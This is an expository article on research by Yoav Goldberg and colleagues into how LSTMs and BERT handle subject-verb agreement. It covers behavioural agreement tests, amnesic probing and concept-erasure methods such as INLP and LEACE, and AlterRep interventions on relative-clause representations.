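# Yoav Goldberg's causal and counterfactual probing of syntax in language models

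## Testing syntax by subject-verb agreement, from LSTMs to BERT

A language model learns from large amounts of ordinary text, without grammatical labels, to assign probabilities to words in a context. Whether it learns the rules of sentence structure and whether it uses them to predict a word are separate questions. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, studied both with several co-authors between 2016 and 2021. They first gave models sentences and checked which verb form the models scored higher. They then altered the numbers inside a model, at first to delete a grammatical property and later to reverse such a property, and recorded how the predictions changed.

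### Why agreement tests structure

An English present-tense verb changes form with the number of its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". When the subject stands right before the verb, a model can choose the right form with a crude rule, such as matching the nearest noun. That rule fails in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the noun nearest the verb is singular. To choose "are", a model has to identify the subject, which depends on how the words group into phrases. Memorising short sequences does not help much, since any number of words can come between a subject and its verb.

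"Cabinet" here is an attractor, a noun that stands between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number. People have trouble with attractors too, when speaking and when reading.

Relative clauses make the problem harder. A relative clause modifies a noun, as "that my cousin likes" does in "the books that my cousin likes". In "the skater the officers love is happy", the attractor "officers" is itself the subject of a verb, so even the rule of matching the most recent subject gives the wrong answer. The verb "love" agrees with the attractor, which reinforces the false cue. The sentence also omits "that", as English allows, so no function word marks the start of the clause.

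A neural language model converts each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them using other words in the sentence. A word's vector at a given layer is its representation at that layer. No entry in the vector is labelled "plural", so to find out whether a representation encodes grammatical number, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes representations as input and learns to output the property. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each entry of the representation h by a learned weight, sums the products, adds a constant b, and outputs "plural" if the total, w·h + b, exceeds zero. The weights w thus define one direction in the space of representations along which singular and plural words separate. Success shows that the property can be read from the representations, but not that the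 model's predictions depend on it, as Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) point out in *The Grammar of Transformers*, their review of 337 articles.

### LSTMs on Wikipedia sentences

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg applied the agreement test to long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running state, with no built-in representation of phrases or clauses. The researchers collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences containing a present-tense verb. They trained the networks on 9% of these sentences and kept 90% for testing because the constructions of interest are rare.

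In the supervised set-up, a network with 50 hidden units received the words before the verb and was trained on correct answers to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. It was wrong in 0.83% of cases. This low error rate is less impressive than it looks because a version that received only the sentence's common nouns, in order, was wrong in 4.2% of cases, so roughly 95% of the agreement cases in Wikipedia require no syntax.

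Sentences with attractors are the informative cases. The supervised network's error rate rose from 4.1% with one attractor to 17.6% with four. The noun-only version got up to 84% of the four-attractor cases wrong, so the full network must have used more than the sequence of nouns. As expected, relative clauses raised the full network's error rate. Among sentences with one attractor, it was 3.2% with no relative clause, 9.9% when a relative clause began with a word such as "that", and 25% when that word was missing.

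Linzen and colleagues then trained the network as a language model, without grammatical supervision. It learned only to predict the next word, and they compared the probabilities it gave to the two forms of the verb, such as "write" and "writes". Its overall error rate was 6.78%, eight times that of the supervised network, and on the hardest sentences it did worse than chance. Because a 50-unit network might be too small to learn both a whole vocabulary and grammar, they also tested a Google language model with 1.04 billion parameters, trained on a billion words. Its error rate was 28.5% on sentences with one attractor, against 32.6% for their own small model on the same sentences, and with four attractors it did worse than a program that always answers "singular".

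They concluded that an LSTM can learn a fair amount of grammatical structure with direct supervision, but that language modelling alone is not a sufficient training signal. The second conclusion soon looked doubtful. By 2018, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had obtained results from an LSTM language model that came very close to the supervised ones, as Goldberg later acknowledged.

### BERT and the masked verb

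Google's BERT, introduced in 2018, is a masked language model, which learns by predicting a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. It is a transformer, a type of network that uses attention to let each word's representation draw on those of all the other words. An LSTM processes a sentence in sequence, but BERT has no explicit notion of word order apart from a marker of each word's position. Goldberg expected this design to fail at syntax.

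Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, tested two sizes of the model, BERT-base and BERT-large, exactly as Google had released them, with no further training. The procedure is simple:

1. Take a complete sentence and replace the verb with BERT's mask symbol, leaving a gap: "the game that the guard hates ___ bad".
2. Run the sentence through BERT and read the scores for the gap.
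3. Compare the score of the correct form, "is", with the score of the incorrect form, "are".
4. Count the item as correct if the correct form scores higher.

Goldberg used three sets of sentences. On the Wikipedia sentences from 2016, both models scored 0.96 or 0.97 whether there was one attractor or four, whereas the LSTM had made more errors as the number of attractors grew.

The second set came from Gulordava and colleagues, who had replaced each content word in natural sentences with a random word of the same part of speech and inflection. The resulting sentences are grammatical but meaningless, like Noam Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so a model cannot rely on what such nouns usually do to choose the verb. BERT-base scored 0.83 and BERT-large 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the earlier LSTM.

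Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen built the third set by hand in 2018, using templates that each isolate one construction. Some of its conditions appear below, with the results Marvin and Linzen reported for their LSTM and for people.

| Agreement condition | BERT-base | BERT-large | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across an object relative clause ("the game that the guard hates is bad") | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
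| The same without "that" | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Across a subject relative clause | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| In a sentential complement | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

On object relative clauses, the LSTM scored at about chance, while BERT performed about as well as people. In the last row, the LSTM outscored BERT, and Goldberg attributed its 0.99 to overfitting to that construction, given its poor scores elsewhere. The larger BERT model was often no better than the smaller one. Goldberg wrote that the results surprised him, and that the nonsense and hand-built sentences "suggest real syntactic generalization is taking place".

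It is hard to say how much of BERT's lead over the LSTM comes from better syntax, and Goldberg warned that their scores are not directly comparable. BERT receives the words after the verb as well as those before it, and it was trained on more text, drawn from Wikipedia and books. The test items also differ. BERT can only fill a gap with a word that is a single token in its vocabulary, so items whose verbs did not meet this condition were excluded, including 23,368 of the 152,300 hand-built pairs.

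Goldberg dropped the "is" and "are" items from the Wikipedia and nonsense sets because the words after the verb can reveal the subject's number. In "the roses are flowers", for example, a model that reads both sides of the verb can use "flowers" to choose "are" without finding the subject. He kept the "is" and "are" items in the hand-built sentences because the words after the verb there, as in "is bad", don't reveal the subject's number. Including the dropped items would have raised the scores slightly.

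### Does the rule hold for any words?

When a test compares only two forms of one verb, a model may prefer the correct form because it is more common or fits the neighbouring words better. Bacon and Regier (2019), in *Does BERT agree?*, used a stricter score. They masked a noun and counted BERT as correct only if the average probability of all nouns with the right grammatical features exceeded that of all nouns with the wrong ones. A typical item involved 1,468 candidate words instead of two. BERT was right on 94.3% of nearly a million items in 26 languages, and its accuracy fell slightly as the distance between the agreeing words and the number of distracting nouns increased. Some items were easier than they should have been because, in French for example, the article still shows the masked noun's number.

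In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) reported a more damaging result. They filled each of Marvin and Linzen's templates with random words to produce 10,000 nonsense sentences per template, such as "the bombings that the tune picks flow". Whenever a noun came between the subject and verb, they made it an attractor. BERT-base did well when the subject and verb were in the same clause with no attractor between them. With a single attractor in an intervening phrase or clause, its accuracy dropped close to chance (50%).

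This contradicts Goldberg's 0.83 less than it seems to, because 311 of his 383 nonsense pairs had no attractor, 63 had one and nine had two. The overall score therefore mostly reflects the easier pairs, those without attractors. On the 63 pairs with one attractor, BERT-base scored 0.81, which is well above chance but based on very few sentences.

The hand-built set is also an imperfect baseline for Lasri and colleagues. It includes sentences without an attractor ("game" and "guard" are both singular), so part of the drop from meaningful to nonsense sentences may reflect a harder mix of items. Their second experiment avoids this problem by taking natural Wikipedia sentences and replacing the word at one position at a time. The largest losses came from replacing the verb itself or words close to it, including the verb inside a relative clause, which has no bearing on the main verb's number.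 These replacements would not have affected a model that applied a purely structural rule. On this evidence, BERT's competence depends partly on familiar word combinations, and the phrase "real syntactic generalization" was too strong for sentences with attractors.

Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, gave 540 test items to online participants and found that people, like BERT, made more agreement errors on meaningless sentences, especially when an attractor was present. BERT's accuracy generally fell further than the participants' did in the attractor conditions.

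A model that learns from word combinations may still learn the general rule. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) varied how predictably particular subjects went with particular verbs in the training text. When that text left open which noun the verb should match, models did poorly on sentences with attractors if the pairings were unpredictable, but approached 100% accuracy as the pairings became more predictable. Familiar pairs apparently helped the models find the subject. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) taught invented nouns to two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images as well as text, by training only the vectors for the new words. In one condition, only the pictures, which showed one creature or several, indicated whether a noun was singular or plural. The models then chose the correct verb forms for these nouns at above-chance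 rates with up to three attractors, though they were less accurate than with real nouns and accuracy declined with each attractor. They seem to have an abstract but imperfect notion of number. Qwen3-VL is a much later model than BERT, so this result does not establish what BERT had learned.

### Later models, and the limit of behavioural tests

The test is now nearly too easy on ordinary English sentences. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, compared the probabilities that models assign to a grammatical sentence and to a copy with broken agreement. In English, the base versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 98.6% to 99.5% of cases. Across the benchmark's languages, however, attractors still reduced the margin by which Llama 3 and Gemma 3 favored the correct sentence. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for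 Human Sentence Processing* (2026) likewise found that transformers reliably reproduce the human attraction effect when the attractor is in a prepositional phrase.

Even a perfect score would not show how a model arrives at its answers. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed agreement through the training of the language model pythia-1b. The model reached 99.0% accuracy after 2,000 training steps and stood at 94.8% at the end, step 143,000. Over that period, the mechanism behind its answers changed considerably, which the accuracy figures alone could not reveal. Early on, two attention heads, the components that carry information from one word position to another, controlled the choice of verb. Later a different head did, and far fewer neurons took part.

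In "the game that the guard hates ___ bad", BERT might prefer "is" because its representations mark "game" as a singular subject, because they mark where the relative clause ends, or because "game" and "is" often occur near each other. Each of these would lead to the same correct answer, so to tell them apart, one has to change the information inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

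## Removing a property: amnesic probing

### What a successful probe leaves open

Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced many findings about what information models' representations contain (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). These findings do not show what the models use, because a probe has its own weights and can rely on directions in the representation that do not affect the model's output.

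Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which the main subjects were all singular, so the subject's number could not help with any decision. A probe still read subject number from one LSTM's representations with 78.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, compared with 79.5% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors. When this type of LSTM started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy fell from 76.5% to 67.7%.

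Probe accuracy might still indicate how well a model handles grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They used probes to reconstruct each sentence's parse tree, which records which word depends on which, from a model's representations, then compared the trees' accuracy with the model's score on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences, one grammatical and one not. Models with more accurate trees did not score reliably better, either overall or on subject-verb agreement. The one exception, agreement in words such as "himself", may be due to chance, because a control probe trained on word meanings also predicted scores on one of the benchmark's grammatical tests.

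The link was no closer for individual sentences. In most models, on three of four difficult sets of pairs, the probe's success in finding the crucial dependency matched the model's success on the pair only 40% to 60% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues changed nothing inside the models, so they could not tell which information the models use. But their result shows that probe scores are a poor substitute for testing behaviour.

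### Deleting what a linear probe reads

To find out what a model uses, Goldberg's group took a method that they had designed for removing gender bias from word vectors. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, called it iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe, with weights w, to read the property from the representations.
2. Delete the direction of w from every representation h by multiplying h by the matrix P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖², where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged and ‖w‖ is the length of w.
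3. Train a new probe on the altered representations and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than the majority rate, the score of always answering with the most common label.

The formula subtracts from h the part that lies along w. Afterwards, w·h is zero for every word, so the probe's total, w·h + b, is always b, and the probe always gives the same answer. The vectors for which w·h is zero make up the nullspace of w. P moves each representation to the nearest vector in this nullspace, which is the smallest change that makes w·h zero.

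One round is rarely enough. For example, if a representation is (−0.5, 0.2, 3) and the first probe separates singular from plural words by the first entry, deleting that direction gives (0, 0.2, 3). A new probe may still separate the words by the second entry, though less well, and deleting that direction gives (0, 0, 3). If no third probe can separate the words, the first two axes are the property subspace, and the third entry stays unchanged. In a real model the directions seldom line up with single entries, but the arithmetic is the same. When a property has more than two labels, the probe has a set of weights for each label, so every round can delete as many directions as there are labels.

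INLP removes only the information that a linear probe can detect. In word vectors, it reduced a linear probe's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy.

### Amnesic probing and its controls

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which properties BERT uses to predict words. If BERT uses part of speech, deleting that information should make its predictions worse. They took the 768-dimensional representations from the last layer of BERT-base, deleted one property, and passed the result to BERT's own output layer, which chooses a word.

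They tested six properties. Coarse part of speech has 12 labels, such as noun and determiner. Fine part of speech has 45, which also distinguish singular from plural. The 41 dependency labels give a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object. The other three properties were named entities (people, places and so on), the start of a phrase, and the end of a phrase.

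Deleting anything from a representation may do damage, so a fall in accuracy proves little by itself. Elazar and colleagues therefore added two controls:

- The random control deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If it does as much damage as the targeted deletion, there is no evidence that BERT uses the property.
- The gold-label control attaches the word's correct label to the altered representation, as 32 extra numbers, and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

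The gold-label control is somewhat lenient because the labels can make up for some unrelated damage. Attaching them to intact representations and retraining raised accuracy 3 to 4 points above BERT's normal level.

In the first experiment, BERT received the whole sentence, including the word to predict, and predicted that word correctly about 94% of the time. The table shows all results as percentages, except the number of directions.

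| Property deleted | Probe accuracy before | Directions deleted | Word prediction after | Random control | Gold-label control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
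| Phrase end | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Deleting coarse part of speech gave the clearest positive result. Word prediction accuracy fell by 32 points, compared with less than 5 for random deletion, and supplying the gold labels restored the accuracy. A probe could identify phrase starts with 85% accuracy, yet word prediction improved very slightly when that information was removed. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the loss in word prediction accuracy, although six cases are too few for a strong test.

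A null result of this kind applies only to the place where the deletion happened. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets. A probe could read how many brackets were open, but deleting the directions it used did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points. Further interventions suggested that the deleted directions do help attention find the partner. BERT may likewise use phrase boundaries before its last layer, as Elazar and colleagues suspected.

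The dependency result is much weaker than the fall to 7.1% suggests. INLP deleted 738 of 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random brought accuracy down to 12.3%. The problem was worse in the masked setting, where the word is hidden and BERT starts at 57.0%. There INLP produced 820 directions, more than the representation has, and both targeted and random deletion left accuracy at 4.67%. With the representation empty, BERT gives the same answer for every gap, and that answer is right 4.67% of the time. The experiment therefore cannot show whether BERT uses dependency labels in masked prediction. Coarse part of speech passed the random-deletion control in the masked setting, with accuracy at 33.3% after targeted deletion and 54.6% after random deletion.

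### Which words and which layers

Deleting coarse part of speech hurt BERT's predictions much more for some word classes than for others. In the masked setting, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, while random deletion did no harm. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%, and random deletion accounts for nearly half of that loss. Knowing that a gap needs a determiner narrows BERT's options far more than knowing that it needs a noun, because English has few determiners and thousands of nouns.

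The wrong answers fit this explanation. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or a verb in 3,982 cases, up from 200.

Elazar and colleagues also deleted properties from earlier layers and then ran the rest of BERT as usual. When the word was visible, deleting coarse part of speech did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, where BERT's accuracy fell by 41 points, although a probe could read the property with over 80% accuracy at every layer. When the word was masked, the damage was greatest around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read part of speech accurately only in the later layers. Deleting phrase boundaries did the most damage in layers 5 to 7 when the word was masked, which supports the suspicion that BERT uses them before the last layer.

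Later layers often rebuilt what INLP had deleted. When the word was visible, deleting the property from any of the first seven layers lowered the scores of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. INLP had presumably left traces that a linear probe cannot detect but that BERT's next layers can convert back into a form it can.

### Methods that delete less

INLP deletes so many directions because a direction that separates two classes well may not be a good one to delete. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, trace the problem to the type of probe that INLP normally uses. The probe's direction depends mainly on the words nearest the boundary between the classes. Deleting that direction can leave most of the other words as separable as before, so INLP needs another round.

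Goldberg's own group proposed one remedy. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduced R-LACE, which alternates between training a linear probe to predict the property and adjusting a projection to make the probe fail. The projection can delete only a fixed number of directions. In BERT's representations of short biographies, a probe identified the person's gender with 99.3% accuracy. Deleting one direction with R-LACE reduced this to 52.5%, about the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender, while deleting one with INLP left it at 99.0%. INLP needed about 100 directions, and deleting them lowered accuracy in predicting the person's profession from 79.1% to 71.9%. With R-LACE, that accuracy was 78.9%.

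Mean projection, the method of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, is simpler than INLP and uses no probe. It takes the average representation of each class, uses the difference between the two averages as w, and deletes that direction with the same formula as INLP, which makes the averages coincide. For gender in word vectors, one such deletion was as effective as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. INLP did better on some tests of the resulting vectors, but adding random deletions to mean projection produced the same gains, so INLP's later rounds seem to act partly like random deletions. Mean projection is sensitive to outliers, because a few extreme vectors can pull an average away from most of its class.

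Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average representation. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes these averages equal with the smallest possible change to the representations. The formula is r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ), where μ is the overall average. W rescales the data so that all directions vary equally and independently, Q keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Suppose the data average zero and the classes differ only in the first entry. Mean projection sets that entry to zero, while LEACE replaces it with the best linear estimate from the other entries, which preserves more of the original vector.

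Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with the word visible. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and INLP removed 360. The damage from LEACE peaked at layer 11, as in the original study, but the damage from INLP peaked at layer 6. They also deleted part of speech from every layer of larger models that predict the next word. For LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random deletion left it unchanged. A cruder deletion method raised the error to 3.24, which would have exaggerated how much the model depends on part of speech.

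### The 2025 re-run

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated amnesic probing on BERT with three of the deletion methods. They covered three of the six properties, because the data for the other three were no longer available. The table shows the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly when the word was visible. Before deletion, this was 94.1%.

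| Deletion | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random, matched to INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Random, matched to mean projection | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random, matched to LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

With INLP, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so the original finding on fine part of speech did not replicate with that method. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference largely to chance, since INLP starts from random weights and this time needed 765 directions for fine part of speech instead of 585.

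The random control also removed more dimensions than the INLP deletion it was meant to match. INLP's 779 directions for dependency labels overlapped, so removing them reduced the dimensions of the data by only 629. Removing 779 random directions is enough to delete all 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell to 4.7%, the same as for an empty representation. The failed control therefore shows that INLP cannot determine whether BERT uses dependency labels.

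Mean projection and LEACE do resolve it. Both delete only about as many directions as there are labels, and deleting that many at random had almost no effect. The targeted deletions still lowered accuracy, whether the word was visible or masked. With the word masked, mean projection lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 44.6% for dependency labels and to 34.2% for fine part of speech. Supplying the gold labels after mean projection or LEACE raised accuracy to about 97% for all three properties, but after INLP it raised accuracy only to 87.1% for dependency labels.

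The re-run therefore confirms the main claim from 2020, that BERT uses this grammatical information when it predicts words, but finds a much smaller effect. Deleting dependency labels lowers word-prediction accuracy by 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, compared with 87 in the original. For coarse part of speech, the drop shrinks from 32 points to 7 and 4, respectively. Fine part of speech now matters more than dependency labels, which had looked most important when INLP deleted nearly the whole representation. The deletions still reduce accuracy far more for determiners than for nouns.

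These smaller figures are more credible, but they come from a single run. Mean projection and LEACE also remove slightly less of the property than INLP does. A probe for dependency labels scored 14.3% after either method and 9.7% after INLP, against a majority rate of 11.4%. Later work scores completeness and selectivity separately.

None of these methods can separate properties that overlap. A word labeled a determiner in the dependency parse is nearly always a determiner by part of speech too, so deleting the dependency labels also deletes much of the part-of-speech information, and supplying the gold labels restores both. The losses are good evidence that BERT uses grammatical categories, but weaker evidence that it uses the relations between words that agreement depends on. Also, if BERT uses a property, we can predict that deleting it will make BERT do worse, but not which word BERT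 will choose instead. AlterRep, which Goldberg and his colleagues introduced in 2021, reverses a property instead of deleting it, so it can test whether BERT's choice of verb shifts in the direction that grammar predicts.

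## Changing a property: relative clauses in BERT

A system that follows English grammar can choose "is" in "the skater the officers love ___ happy" only if it registers that the relative clause "the officers love" ends before the gap. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) asked whether BERT uses its record of that boundary when it chooses between "is" and "are". The team included Linzen and Goldberg, who had worked together on the 2016 LSTM tests.

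Their method, AlterRep, reverses that record. If BERT uses the boundary, marking the gap as inside the clause should make BERT more likely to predict the wrong verb "are", which agrees with "officers".

### How AlterRep works

AlterRep starts from the directions that INLP finds, here with probes that separate words inside a relative clause from words outside one. Each direction w has length 1 and lies at right angles to the others. AlterRep then changes a representation h in three steps:

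1. Split h into the part outside the property subspace, called n, and a component along each direction, (w·h)w.
2. Give every component the sign of the wanted value, positive for "inside the clause" and negative for "outside". A component that already has the right sign keeps it.
3. Multiply the components by a positive number α and add them back to n.

In symbols, with the sum running over all the directions, the two new representations are:

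- inside: h⁺ = n + α Σ |w·h| w
- outside: h⁻ = n − α Σ |w·h| w

The representation (−0.5, 0.2, 3) can serve as an example again, with the first two axes as the property subspace. The two probes classify this word differently, since its first entry is negative and its second is positive. With α = 4, the "inside" version is (2, 0.8, 3) and the "outside" version is (−2, −0.8, 3). Amnesic probing would have produced (0, 0, 3). The third entry stays the same in all three cases.

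When α is 1, a component that changes sign moves to the same distance on the other side of the probe's boundary. Larger values move it further and also enlarge the components that already had the right sign, so the "outside" version of a word that was already outside is an exaggerated copy of the original.

After the change, all the original probes must predict the wanted value. In the dot product of h⁺ with one direction w, the part n and the components along the other directions contribute nothing, because they are orthogonal to w. This leaves α|w·h|, which is positive unless w·h is zero. For h⁻ the result is −α|w·h|, which is negative under the same condition. The proof omits the constant b that a linear probe usually adds, so a probe with a large b could still predict the other value when the component is small.

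This guarantee covers the probes that defined the subspace but not BERT itself, whose later layers may use other directions to detect the boundary. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) checked AlterRep's effects with separately trained probes.

### Training the probes and testing the verb

The training sentences came from templates that Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen wrote for an earlier study of LSTMs, *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations* (2019). They cover five types of relative clause. Two further sets of sentences have nearly the same words in nearly the same order, but join two verbs with "and" instead of using a relative clause.

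| Sentence type | Example |
|---|---|
| Object clause | The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country. |
| Object clause, reduced | The conspiracy the employee welcomed divided the country. |
| Passive clause | The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee divided the country. |
| Passive clause, reduced | The conspiracy welcomed by the employee divided the country. |
| Subject clause | The employee that welcomed the conspiracy searched the buildings. |
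| Coordination, matched to object and passive clauses | The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the country. |
| Coordination, matched to subject clauses | The employee welcomed the conspiracy and searched the buildings. |

Each set had 4,800 sentences, and the team found a separate subspace for each type of clause. The coordination sentences prevent a probe from succeeding just by learning which words tend to occur in relative clauses. In "my cousin that liked the book hated movies", "book" is inside a relative clause and "cousin" is outside it. In "my cousin liked the book and hated movies", "book" is not in a relative clause.

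All verbs in the training sentences were in the past tense, which in English seldom marks number ("liked" goes with both "cousin" and "cousins"). If the subspace also encoded number, changing it could alter the verb directly rather than through the clause boundary, which would invalidate the experiment. The safeguard is not quite complete, since the "was" in the full passive clause does mark number.

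Ravfogel and colleagues used eight INLP directions per subspace. More directions would capture more of the property but also more unrelated information, and 768 would span the whole representation.

For the test, they used Marvin and Linzen's hand-built sentences with "is" or "are" as the main verb and added matching sentences with passive clauses, giving 1,750 sentences per construction. They masked the verb, ran BERT up to one layer, and replaced the masked verb's representation with its "inside" or "outside" version at α = 4. They left the representations of "skater", "officers" and every other word unchanged at that layer, then ran the remaining layers as usual. They repeated this separately for each layer.

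The measure was the probability of error, P(wrong) / (P(wrong) + P(right)), which uses only the probabilities of the two verb forms. For example, if BERT gives the correct form "is" a probability of 0.46 and the wrong form "are" 0.04, the probability of error is 0.04/0.50, or 8%. This measure can show a shift in BERT's preference even when the preferred form stays the same.

The team derived three predictions for a model that follows the grammar:

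1. In sentences with an attractor, the "inside" change raises the probability of error and the "outside" change lowers it.
2. In other sentences, neither change has an effect. In "the officers that love the skaters ___ nice", both nouns are plural, so "are" is correct whichever noun the verb agrees with. "The officer ___ nice" has no relative clause at all.
3. If BERT encodes the boundary in the same way for every type of relative clause, directions learned from one type also work on the others.

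### What happened to the verb

The middle layers of BERT-base largely behaved as predicted. Before the intervention, BERT chose the right verb in 95% of sentences with attractors, with an average probability of error of 8%. Marking the gap as inside the clause raised that probability by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest increase in layer 7 of 12. On average, BERT still favored the correct verb, so the boundary information in these eight directions only partly determines its choice.

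Marking the gap as outside lowered the probability of error in layers 5 and 6, but by at most 2 points, and the error bars before and after the change overlapped. BERT had presumably encoded most of these gaps as outside already, so there was little room for improvement. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore looked separately at the sentences in which BERT had given the wrong verb a higher probability. In these, the probability of error fell by up to 16 points in layer 6, and across the settings they tried, the change corrected up to 30% of the errors.

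The 30% needs some caution because these sentences are only about one in 20, and accuracy on them starts at 0%, so any disturbance strong enough to change BERT's answers would look like an improvement. The 14-point rise needs caution too, because almost any disturbance to a model that is right 95% of the time will lower its accuracy.

The controls largely answer this for the rise in error. The same changes, at the same strength, had no significant effect on sentences without attractors or without relative clauses. If the changes had damaged BERT's encoding of grammatical number, errors should have increased there too. In one of these controls, "the bankers knew the officer ___ nice", the gap is inside an embedded clause that is not a relative clause. BERT's choices held steady there, which suggests that the directions do not mark embedded clauses in general. The team also repeated the experiment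 with ten random subspaces of the same size. These produced very small changes in some cases, in a pattern that matched none of the predictions.

In every layer after the initial word embeddings, a linear probe could tell words inside a relative clause from words outside with over 90% accuracy, for all five clause types. But only changes in layers 5 to 8 affected the verb as grammar predicts, so probes alone would have been misleading about where this information matters.

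Two things may explain why the effect appears in the middle layers. Later layers may undo an early change by rebuilding the boundary from the other words, which AlterRep does not alter. By the time of a late change, BERT may have already determined the verb's number, so the boundary no longer matters. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) provides some support for the second explanation. Hao and Linzen used sentences from the 2021 study but reversed the number of the subject instead of the clause boundary. They found that BERT encodes this number at the subject's position in the first layer and at the masked verb's position in the last.

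Ravfogel and colleagues also tested a larger BERT and four smaller ones.

| Model | Layers | Length of representation | Layers with the predicted rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 12 to 17 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 5 to 8 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 512 | 4 and 5 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 512 | 2 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 256 | 3 |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 128 | none |

Random subspaces had larger effects in the smaller models than in BERT-base, probably because eight directions make up about 6% of the dimensions in BERT-tiny but only about 1% in BERT-base. So the table counts a layer in the smaller models only if the relative-clause subspace had a larger effect than the random ones. The failure in BERT-tiny is therefore hard to interpret. Two layers may be too few for the model to mark a boundary and then use it, or the intervention may change too much of such short vectors.

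### Does BERT have one category of relative clause?

Directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected BERT-base's choice of verb in sentences with other types, in the same pattern but more weakly. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that BERT represents relative clauses partly as an abstract category and partly as separate types. The transfer rules out some simple explanations, such as a direction that only registers the word "that", which would not work for reduced clauses because they lack the word.

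But the five types could share something less abstract than a grammatical category. Prasad and colleagues ran into this problem in 2019. They trained each of 75 LSTM language models a little further on 20 sentences of one type, then measured how much less surprising other sentences became to the model. Training on one type of relative clause helped more with other relative clauses than with coordination, as if the models had grouped relative clauses together. But models with no earlier training showed the grouping just as strongly, probably because the word "and" appears in every coordination sentence and in none of the others.

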